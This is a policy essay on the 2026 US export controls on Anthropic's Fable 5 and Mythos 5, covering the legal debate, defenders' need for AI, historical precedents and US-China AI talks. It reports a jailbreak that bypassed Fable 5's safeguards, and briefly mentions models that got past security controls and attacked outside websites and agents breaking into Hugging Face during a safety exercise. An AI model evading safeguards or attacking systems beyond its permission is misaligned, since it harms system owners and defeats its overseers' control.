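On June 30 Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer, including for deemed exports (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

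Anthropic described its side of the settlement more fully in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported bypass more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

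Some government control continued after the licensing order ended. On the day Commerce lifted the requirement, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before giving Mythos 5 to its remaining American and foreign partners. An administration official had already told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first. OpenAI's vetting of customers for GPT-5.6 also came at the government's request, according to Sobhan, though no public export order covered that model. The companies had in effect accepted a licensing system without published rules, and OpenAI had apparently done so without needing a formal licence.

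### How serious the bypass was

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and reach the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and when Anthropic refused, it reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that nothing would have happened if it had paused access.

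Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the demonstration it had seen turned up a small number of minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. Before release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had worked with Anthropic to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills at once. The company said that no developer can probably achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and that recalling a model over every narrow bypass would essentially halt new models across the industry.

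Anthropic says that in later tests every model it tried, including its small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. This evidence comes from the company with the most to lose, but it has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic also says the government's own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The administration has published no technical evidence for its view.

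Still, the incremental-risk test favours Anthropic only if officials were worried about what this bypass had produced. They may have been worried about the underlying model. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, so a universal jailbreak would give the public much of what Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders, and Anthropic expects that someone will probably find one eventually. Officials could therefore see even a trivial bypass as a sign that the safeguards were weaker than the company believed. But the sign is weak, because many hours of testing had found nothing broader, and it seems too little to justify withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people on an afternoon's notice.

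The bypass also can't explain the whole order. Mythos 5 was already available only to vetted partners and had fewer safeguards to bypass, yet the order covered it too. The partial reopening makes more sense as a response to the argument over the Glasswing list, because on June 26 Lutnick restored access to the more dangerous model first, for American organisations that he could name. Hoefer mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had used Mythos and might distil it. He cautions that the report relies on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the concern.

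### Whether a query is an export

When a customer types a question into Fable 5 and gets text back, whether anything has been exported depends on what the government claims to control. Rozenshtein distinguishes between the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model, and export law applies differently to each.

Weights fit best because they are the technology itself, but a control on them would apply to Anthropic's foreign engineers and hardly any customers. Rozenshtein points out that it might also deny access to some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

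Rozenshtein finds a stronger legal argument in the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for an attack tool might qualify. The user receives that information, so the transfer is easy to show. This helps explain why he calls the legal framework "facially plausible". But most answers would have nothing to do with any controlled item. A ban on every answer, including translations and recipes, would also require the claim that the filters can't be trusted to stop the dangerous ones. Rozenshtein says this too, and it makes the legal question depend on the factual dispute about the bypass.

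Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the journal's blog, is more sceptical. Its main argument is that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and a customer of Fable 5 sees neither the weights nor the code. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce might answer that customers can distil the model. But the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make the model's answers a release.

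The analogy is good, but the essay dismisses Rozenshtein's theory about answers too quickly. It objects that the letter named the models and never mentioned answers, which is a fair reading. It also objects that future answers are only "potential" because they don't exist yet, but every export licence concerns a transfer that hasn't happened yet. The essay also suggests that Anthropic could use an exception for widely disseminated software. That is hard to reconcile with its main argument, because if customers never receive the model, Anthropic hasn't disseminated it to them.

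The House seems to have shared some of the doubt about whether existing law covers remote access. Rozenshtein notes that in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access to controlled technology. The House would have had little reason to pass the bill if existing law clearly covered such access.

### The letter and the statute

Just Security and Rozenshtein wrote before Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, so they had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security pointed to Commerce's power to send "is informed" letters about weapons of mass destruction. It concluded that such letters were routine, but that an order against all foreign nationals everywhere was unprecedented. The Harvard essay was written with access to the letter's text, which relied on a different legal basis.

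Lutnick cited section 744.22, a regulation on exports that might serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He applied it to everyone from a Norwegian student to Anthropic's engineers, and didn't say which intelligence use he had in mind. He also cited a provision of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

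The best defence of this breadth is the risk of diversion. A Chinese intelligence officer is unlikely to open an account from Beijing under his own name, so a department that feared such users might reasonably distrust every foreign account. Lutnick's letter of June 26 gives this some support, since he wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks". But diversion could happen just as easily through an American customer, whom the order did not restrict. And if the risk was serious enough to bar Canadians and Britons, one would expect the letter to say more about it.

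Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about this on June 18. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked for the factual basis for finding a risk of military intelligence use. They also asked whether the department had held the consultation and given the public notice that, as they read the act, must come before a new control on emerging technology. Their other questions included who would decide on restoring access and whether the department had tested competing models against the same standard.

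Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Herrera and Nolan also question whether the order could withstand a First Amendment challenge, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. On balance, the sceptics have the better case on customers' access, but a weaker one on employees who handled the weights. The Harvard essay mentions a lawsuit that a company called Legion Legaltech filed on June 23, but the controls ended within a week, before any court had ruled.

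A list entry would have been better in several ways. Companies would have known the threshold in advance, the same rule would have applied to OpenAI and Google, and allies could have had their own tier. The administration had announced the rescission of the Diffusion Rule but had not completed it, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that 4E091 was still on the list in June 2026, unenforced. The Harvard essay is therefore mistaken that the bureau rescinded the rule in May 2025, which is its reason for calling a list entry unlikely, and Rozenshtein is mistaken that Trump rescinded it immediately on returning to office. Commerce could have revived 4E091, but it would have had to adopt part of a Biden rule that it had spent a year criticising.

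Even then, 4E091 covered weights, and the government wanted to stop people from using a model whose weights did not move. A licensing system that covered users would need both a list entry for the models and a law like the Remote Access Security Act. The Harvard essay also considers sanctions law, which the Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud services to Russia. It finds this legal basis even weaker, because Congress has barred using that law to restrict "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

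### Foreign users and allied governments

Foreign governments and companies had been asking for access to Mythos since April to check their own software, and some had received it. The order cut them off along with everyone else. Axios reported that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. When Lutnick reopened Mythos 5 on June 26, German employees of a listed American bank could use it again, but German banks still could not.

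By contrast, a dual-use system normally gives allies easier terms than rivals. Anthropic was already keeping its best models from foreign adversaries, according to Axios, so the June order mostly cut off allies, neutral countries and Americans. This is the strongest evidence that the order was a poor example of export licensing, and supporters of licensing can fairly say that the order doesn't count against a better design.

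European officials and other American allies were frustrated that they now depended on decisions in Washington, according to Semafor. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. At the G7 summit in France on June 17, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI rules. If allies turn to their own AI, controls meant to protect the American lead could shrink the market that funds it. But the frustration lasted eighteen days, and building a European equivalent of Mythos would take far longer.

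The order created a new kind of legal risk for companies that use AI. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to trace every internal tool and automated process that might send a request to a controlled model, including tools that switch to the newest model automatically. Otherwise, a company could break the rules without anyone choosing to use Fable 5, because a foreign colleague had opened a programming tool that called the model in the background.

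### Telling users apart

The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Inspectors can check a machine's serial number and visit the factory that bought it. They can do neither with an online model. A customer can hide their location with a cheap VPN, a service that routes their traffic through another country, and an American could pass the model's answers on to a foreigner.

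This claim is too broad. The United States has controlled exports of software and technical data for decades, and a provider can cut off access to an online model, which it can't do with downloaded software. Anthropic switched off both models worldwide within five hours of the letter. The difficulty is deciding who should lose access. Checking a few hundred organisations is possible, as Glasswing and Lutnick's annex show, but checking the nationality of hundreds of millions of people would be slow, intrusive and easy to cheat. Licences therefore look workable for a model like Mythos 5, which goes to known institutions, and close to unworkable for a consumer product like Fable 5.

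R Street's complaint about selective enforcement is stronger. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do what the bypass had made Fable 5 do, and the government imposed no similar controls on it. Anthropic was also in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon at the time, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. An official told Axios that other models didn't reach Mythos's level. That may be true of the models' full abilities, but outsiders can't check because nobody has published the standard. R Street adds that the executive order of June 2 expressly ruled out mandatory licensing for frontier models, and that Commerce imposed something very similar ten days later.

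Amodei himself had called that month for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, based on outside assessments and with safeguards against political favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should create such a system by law, with clear standards and a defined process. The control list has had no entry for model weights since November 19, so if Commerce wants to restrict another model quickly, it will probably still use a private letter.

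## The case that models are general tools which defenders need

Within two days of the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, more than 40 cybersecurity professionals had signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter, and Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) lists executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos among the signatories. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 people had signed by June 16. The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, who could get the same help from other American or Chinese models.

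Many of the order's critics argue more broadly that the law should govern what people do with a model, not the model itself. Criminal law already treats hacking this way. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who break into a computer, whether they used an AI model, a free tool or a stolen password.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that a model usually can't tell whether a request is harmful. A criminal who wants an employee's password might have a model summarise the employee's social media posts and then write a friendly email about sailing. Neither request is malicious in itself, and only the criminal knows how they fit together. A model strict enough to refuse such requests would be useless to marketers.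 Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want defenders to rely mainly on email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training, which work no matter who or what wrote the email.

Laws on use deter only people whom the police can reach. Ransomware gangs often work from countries that won't extradite them, and foreign intelligence services don't worry about American prosecutors. A model can also do damage that no user wanted. Ding and Anderson write in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported over the summer of 2026 that their own models had got past security controls and attacked outside websites. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that better security stops a misbehaving model as well as a criminal. Their essay doesn't cover military AI, so it is of little help to officials who want to class a model by what an army could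 do with it.

### Finding flaws to fix them

Stamos argues that a model can't write secure code unless it can find the flaws in its own work. In an interview with Hendrix, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (2026), he said Anthropic had always meant Fable 5 to look for individual flaws, and that Amazon's researchers had got it to do this and to write some proofs of concept. A proof of concept is a short program that shows a flaw is real by triggering it. Attackers can build on one, but defenders need them too. The internet company Cloudflare found that it could act on Mythos Preview's reports more quickly than on those of other models because they more often came with a working proof, so its engineers spent less time wondering whether a flaw existed.

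Finding flaws and fixing them can be separated to some extent, though. *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics*, a flyingpenguin blog post against the order, claims that they are a single skill, but also praises Fable 5 for refusing reconnaissance while accepting repair work. If Fable 5 could do that, a developer can partly separate the two. Stamos also distinguishes Fable 5 from Mythos, which can search the entire Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and chain what it finds into a complete attack. Amazon didn't claim that Fable 5 could do this. So the argument that repair and attack need the same search is stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. Defenders want the larger search too, and Stamos says that the security company Palo Alto Networks spent about a million dollars having Mythos search its own code.

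Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers as a precedent in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Programmers have for years used these tools, which feed malformed input to other software until something crashes. Fuzzers find certain flaws at a scale no human can match, and anyone can download one. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems under test.

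Fuzzers are good evidence that a tool for finding flaws can be public without disaster. But a fuzzer mostly reports crashes, and an expert still has to work out whether and how a crash can be exploited. Stamos says Mythos is especially good at writing working exploits, so it removes a step that used to protect people. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier changes were rough, and that for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines.

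### Many defenders and few attackers

Defenders have to close every flaw while an attacker needs only one, but nearly every organisation with a computer is a defender. Supporters of wide access infer that defenders have far more work for a model on general sale, and so gain more from it. Defenders can also share the results, since one repair to a popular program protects everybody who installs it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Anthropic's Mythos Is Here* similarly describes the theory behind Project Glasswing as a bet that fixing bugs scales better than exploiting them. Anthropic also expects defenders to gain more in the long run, but thinks attackers could have the advantage at first if developers release models carelessly.

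Glasswing had only about 200 members when the June order arrived, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The White House and Anthropic had already disagreed about letting more organisations in. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA before the order, notes that OpenAI went further than Anthropic with what it called "controlled acceleration", in which vetted defenders get stronger tools in tiers, faster than criminals can adapt. OpenAI's plan still involved vetting, so like Anthropic and the White House, it did not want to sell the strongest hacking tools to everyone.

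An easier way to help those outside the group is to share information, which doesn't necessarily mean sharing the model. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) asks companies to share as much as possible about what such models find and how. This would help a large software company more than a volunteer who maintains a program alone and already has more bug reports than they have time to handle. Defenders outnumber attackers, but many are short of time, and a better search tool gives them more bugs to fix.

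The case for giving defenders advanced AI doesn't depend on AI being an ordinary technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects their "normal technology" label but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right. It says AI is so unusual that slowing down defenders while adversaries speed up would be especially dangerous.

### Small utilities and poorer countries

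The organisations least likely to get early access are often the easiest to attack. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Carol Kuntz and Lauryn Williams add volunteer software projects and local water and electricity companies in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They expect all of these to lag because they lack money, urgency and technical staff. They want Congress to pay for repairs and technology companies to release some of their defensive tools for free. Google sells such tools and its charitable arm funded the report, but the proposals would also cost the industry money.

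These details suggest that access to a model is only part of what a small utility needs. A town waterworks runs control software that it bought from a supplier and usually can't change, so it would gain more from the supplier having Mythos 5 than from having the model itself. It would gain most from an engineer to install the update. Kuntz and Williams say the risk to small businesses may be falling as they move their data to large cloud providers, which protect them as well as they protect big customers, but a pumping station can't move to the cloud.

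Poorer countries' access can also depend on Washington's goodwill. The June order showed that the US government could cut off every foreign user in an afternoon. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) predicts that some governments will respond by avoiding American AI and turning to Chinese products, which are often cheaper and easier to adapt. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* compares this to chips, where Chinese efforts had been slow for decades until US sales restrictions gave Beijing a reason to hurry. A government that could lose access may well be safer with a somewhat worse open-weight model that nobody can switch off.

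It may not always have that choice. The Stimson Center expected an open equivalent of Mythos within a year, based on an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. But in November Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive abilities of their newest models, and that Alibaba had released its latest flagship without the weights. China's commerce ministry had proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If this trend continues, both superpowers could end up withholding the best tools from poorer countries.

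### Power in a few hands

When officials call a model a strategic asset, they strengthen the few companies that can build one and the government that decides who may use it. This is the Stimson Center's main objection to tighter control. It also worries that a government can use safety measures to punish companies it dislikes. The June order followed a public fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Rostoum is more concerned about the companies. She says Anthropic was in practice acting as a regulator, deciding who could use the model and who would learn about its discoveries, because no public body had rules for either.

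Kapoor and Narayanan call a government action extraordinary if it responds to predicted harm, restricts people who haven't caused the harm, and avoids the normal lawmaking process. The more of these criteria an action meets, they say, the stronger its justification should be. They wrote before the June order, which meets all three. Nobody had reported an attack using Fable 5, the restrictions fell on Anthropic and its customers, and Commerce imposed them by private letter.

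They also expect restrictions to grow. A rule against selling one model does little if a similar one is available elsewhere a few months later, so officials would next have to restrict open-weight models, then require approval for every release, and perhaps limit where researchers can travel. The evidence so far is mixed. The government lifted the June order after eighteen days and removed model weights from the export list in November, but it also began to expect companies to consult it before releasing their strongest models.

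Relying on a few models is also a practical danger. An open letter quoted by Willison (2026) warns that a handful of closed models would become single points of failure that outsiders could not inspect. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when so many people used Microsoft Windows that one worm could infect computers worldwide.

However, this argument doesn't support what most of the security executives asked for. If Commerce leaves Anthropic alone, Anthropic still sets the price, chooses the safeguards and can close any account. People who are mainly worried about concentrated power need open weights or public ownership. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, calls for publicly funded open models whose biases people can examine. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour open releases, but they concede that these could make any superintelligent AI harder to control.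 They consider that outcome speculative, while for Aschenbrenner it is the main reason to want a government project.

### Encryption on the munitions list

The United States has classed security software as a weapon before. Until 1996, most strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, was on the US Munitions List alongside tanks and missiles. Officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide from American intelligence. Companies had to weaken the encryption in browsers they sold abroad. The government also opened a criminal investigation into Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program, PGP, had spread overseas through the internet.

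Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. Snuffle turned a hash function, a common and unrestricted tool, into a cipher, which the government did restrict, so a few lines of code separated ordinary software from a munition. Bernstein sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and in December that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained it. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a binding decision from the appeals court.

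President Clinton had already moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's dual-use list in late 1996, and further changes in 2000 let companies export most of it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the same technology later made online banking and shopping possible. The old restrictions were meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but they also made Americans less secure. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export versions and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

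The episode shows that officials can badly underestimate the civilian value of a security technology, and that a military label can last for years after it stops making sense. But encryption mainly protects its users and made spying harder as it spread, while wider access to a model like Mythos 5 could make break-ins easier. Bernstein's legal argument is also a poor fit. He wanted to publish a text that other mathematicians could read, while Anthropic sells access to model weights that nobody can read and that it does not want to publish. The export ban on encryption looked absurd partly because protesters could print an algorithm on a T-shirt. A frontier model needs a data centre, so a government has a much better chance of controlling it, at least while its developer keeps the weights private.

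### Intrusion software on the dual-use list

The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 entries on intrusion software are a closer precedent, because they concern tools for breaking in. Governments wanted to stop companies such as Gamma Group in Britain and Hacking Team in Italy from selling spyware to repressive regimes. The members defined intrusion software roughly as software that evades a computer's defences to take data or make a program follow outside instructions. They did not list the software itself, but they did list the systems that generate or deliver it and the technology for developing it.

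That last item also described much of what security researchers send each other. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product has to explain how to exploit it, or the company may not believe the report. When the Commerce Department proposed an American version of the rule in May 2015, it got more than 200 comments, many from alarmed security firms and researchers. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because it couldn't be sure contestants could legally hand over their discoveries. Hacking Team, meanwhile, had obtained a general export licence from the Italian government, which didn't revoke it until 2016.

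Commerce never completed its proposal. American negotiators went back to Wassenaar with technical advisers, including Katie Moussouris, who later signed the 2026 letter. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The United States adopted the revised controls in 2021 and added an exception for many legitimate cybersecurity exports.

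Supporters of the general-tool view can cite this as evidence, since the members fixed the rule by considering what people were doing with the technology. But the controls on intrusion tools remained, and most researchers adapted to them. So the episode is better evidence for careful drafting and early consultation with experts than for having no controls.

An exemption for honest purposes would also be harder to apply to a model. When a researcher reports a flaw to Microsoft, officials can check the recipient, the message and usually the researcher's reputation. When a customer asks a model to test some code, the developer often can't tell whether the customer owns it. On the other hand, the 2013 rule affected thousands of researchers in many countries, while only a few companies run frontier models. Those companies can at least check who their customers are before unlocking the strongest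 features, as Glasswing did.

### How fast defenders patch

The best argument against wide access is that exploiting a flaw can be much faster than fixing it everywhere. Someone has to confirm the flaw, write a patch and test it. Every user then has to install it, and a hospital may wait for a night when it can safely restart its systems. Once the patch is out, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Expel's *Anthropic Mythos what to know part two* suggests that Microsoft's monthly release of patches may already favour attackers for this reason. A model that reads code well makes the comparison easier for people with little skill.

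Even before Mythos, attackers were exploiting flaws faster than defenders could patch them. The security firm Mandiant calculated that attackers first exploited a flaw an average of 63 days after the patch's release in 2018 and 2019, but only five days after it in 2023. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations needed about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that the US government lists as known targets of attack. These averages come from different samples, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. The WannaCry attack fits the pattern. It shut down hospitals on May 12, 2017, although Microsoft had released the patch on March 14.

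AI could also speed up repairs. Kuntz and Williams describe systems that scan new code and fix its weaknesses before anyone uses it, but they say the strongest results so far come from pilots and controlled settings. They also cite experts who warn that AI introduces new vulnerabilities in more than 10 percent of the code it writes. According to the Stimson Center, the administration proposed cutting $700 million for 2027 from CISA, the public cyber-defence agency that might help small organisations catch up.

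Some equipment will never get a patch. A pump controller can outlive the company that made it, and replacing it may cost a small town more than it spends on computers in a decade. The owner can disconnect it from the internet or put a modern device in front of it to block suspicious traffic, which helps but doesn't remove the flaw. A better tool for finding flaws mostly confirms what such owners already know, but a criminal could use it to learn how to get in.

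Defenders have two partial answers. TrustedSec's *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* argues that most organisations suffer more from stolen passwords, phishing and long-known flaws than from new flaws. A company can deal with much of that without having to patch new flaws before attackers exploit them. Stamos, who sells AI security products and so has an interest in the answer, agrees that defenders probably can't protect themselves by patching alone. He wants them to use the models to detect and stop intruders too, and thinks Fable 5 looked promising for this before the government withdrew it.

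He also asks whether the software in use contains a limited number of serious flaws or whether each better model will find more. Nobody can answer this yet. If the number is limited, defenders could use a head start to fix most of the dangerous flaws, and wide release would be fairly safe afterwards. If every new model finds more, defenders will need a new head start each time, and restrictions that began as temporary could become routine.

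Most of these writers accept some delay. The Stimson Center says that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first of its kind. Kapoor and Narayanan think that limits on access might help in the short run and consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention. Kuntz and Williams support the 30-day government review in the June executive order, though they don't expect it to find or fix every problem. American agencies have sometimes kept software flaws for their own spying, but Kuntz and Williams recommend that agencies keep none that the review uncovers, because a Chinese model might find the same ones within months.

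## The case for limits agreed between rival states

People who want rival states to agree on limits point out that a licensing office in Washington has no power over Chinese models, and that a careless release in either country could give criminals everywhere a tool for breaking into hospitals and banks. They think a government that classes its models as national assets treats a shared danger as an advantage to be won. Each side then hurries because it fears the other will get ahead, and both are tempted to cut back on testing. If both accepted the same limit, each could slow down without falling behind.

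The case for agreed limits is strongest for outcomes that neither government wants, such as a model that its developer can't control. It is weaker for hacking skill, because both governments want that skill for their spies.

### Who wants limits

In March 2024, two years before Mythos, scientists including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI, including that no system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Developers have probably crossed that line already, or come close. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US government's international broadcaster VOA, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

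The heads of American labs made their own appeals in September 2026. On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, according to the news agency ANI. On September 23 the two men briefed the UN Security Council on the risks, the Associated Press reported. Both men's companies could benefit if a limit froze their lead. Amodei has also long wanted to keep advanced chips from China, so he supports limits while seeking a lead over China.

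The Security Council can't impose a limit on the United States or China, the countries that matter most, because each has a veto. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI governance in 2025, but both cover only civilian uses, so they leave out most of what leads a government to call a model a strategic asset.

Some American politicians want to go much further than the labs. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Congress could impose a pause only on companies within its reach, so many of her colleagues would see it as surrender unless China took a matching step. Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, although he concedes it has some bad elements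 and needs watching.

### One dialogue with two names

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States in September, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. Trump then received Xi Jinping at the White House on September 24, and the White House announced further talks on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a separate channel for calming serious AI incidents. The Greek technology site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement didn't specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other.

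The US government calls the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In the official Chinese account, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (李 and 颜, 2026), written for the Xinhua news agency, Xi proposes to continue an "AI dialogue", and the American term does not appear. The difference would matter mainly if the two sides wanted a binding agreement, because they would then have to define which systems it covered. The American legal definition is too broad to help with that.

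On November 10 Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But the main result American officials announced from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on November 19 was an agreement that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

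Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimal limits on AI. *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* (張, 2026) reports that when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions. Their understanding appears in no written statement, according to VOA. China's foreign ministry said only that both countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation once. Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden was narrower but clearer, since it kept the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands.

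The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that China and the United States had confirmed the 27th for the next session of their AI dialogue. No results appear to be public.

### How Beijing describes AI

China's government has called AI a strategic technology for longer than Washington has. The State Council's 2017 national AI plan used that term and described AI as a new focus of international competition. Abroad, Chinese officials mostly talk about sharing. At the White House, Xi said the two countries should each use their strengths and not guard against each other.

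In mid-November, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, promised to protect AI-related goods, software and know-how that would give an adversary a substantial military or intelligence advantage. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed circles around it, according to the Hong Kong financial news service etnet (*【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」*, 2026). Days later, China agreed to hold an AI dialogue with Australia, which had signed the American declaration (UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*). This suggests that China's offer to cooperate isn't empty, though a country that can't buy the best chips has an obvious interest in making it.

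Beijing also wants the UN to be the main forum. At a press conference covered by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), a reporter suggested that China was giving up its broad multilateral approach, since the new channel with Washington seemed closer to the American preference for narrow talks on safety and warnings between particular parties. The spokesman repeated China's support for the UN and said China was also willing to keep talking to Washington. China may be doing both, since an incident channel doesn't rule out a larger agreement elsewhere.

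Scholars in China are fairly hopeful. A Fudan University analysis (2026), published after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, argues that the meeting moved AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue and calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a system. This topic would suit both governments better than a debate about values, because each already expects something of its own developers before release.

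China has some export limits of its own. In 2020 it began to require licences for exporting certain recommendation algorithms, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. The commerce ministry's proposed ban on exporting AI attack tools would go further, and Alibaba's decision to withhold its newest weights had a similar effect. If both countries kept the models best at hacking off the internet, they would have a limit in practice without signing anything. Each could easily check most of the other's compliance, because anyone can download a published model, but a secret transfer to a friendly government would be much harder to detect.

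### Keeping certain targets off limits

Nobody can prove that a state has deleted a model, because a copy fits on a few hard drives. A workable agreement therefore has to limit something that other states can detect, such as an attack that the victim notices or a data centre that is visible in satellite images.

The simplest limit would forbid cyberattacks on hospitals, whatever tool the attacker used, so states would not need to count or define AI models. It would have to cover programs that spread by themselves, as WannaCry and NotPetya did, or states could claim that they never targeted a hospital. States would also have to act against criminals on their own territory, because criminals carry out most cyberattacks on hospitals.

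A cyberattack on a hospital is easy to detect because the computers stop working. Identifying the attacker can take months, and the best evidence often comes from spying that the victim's government won't reveal. Other states then have to trust that government's accusation without seeing the evidence.

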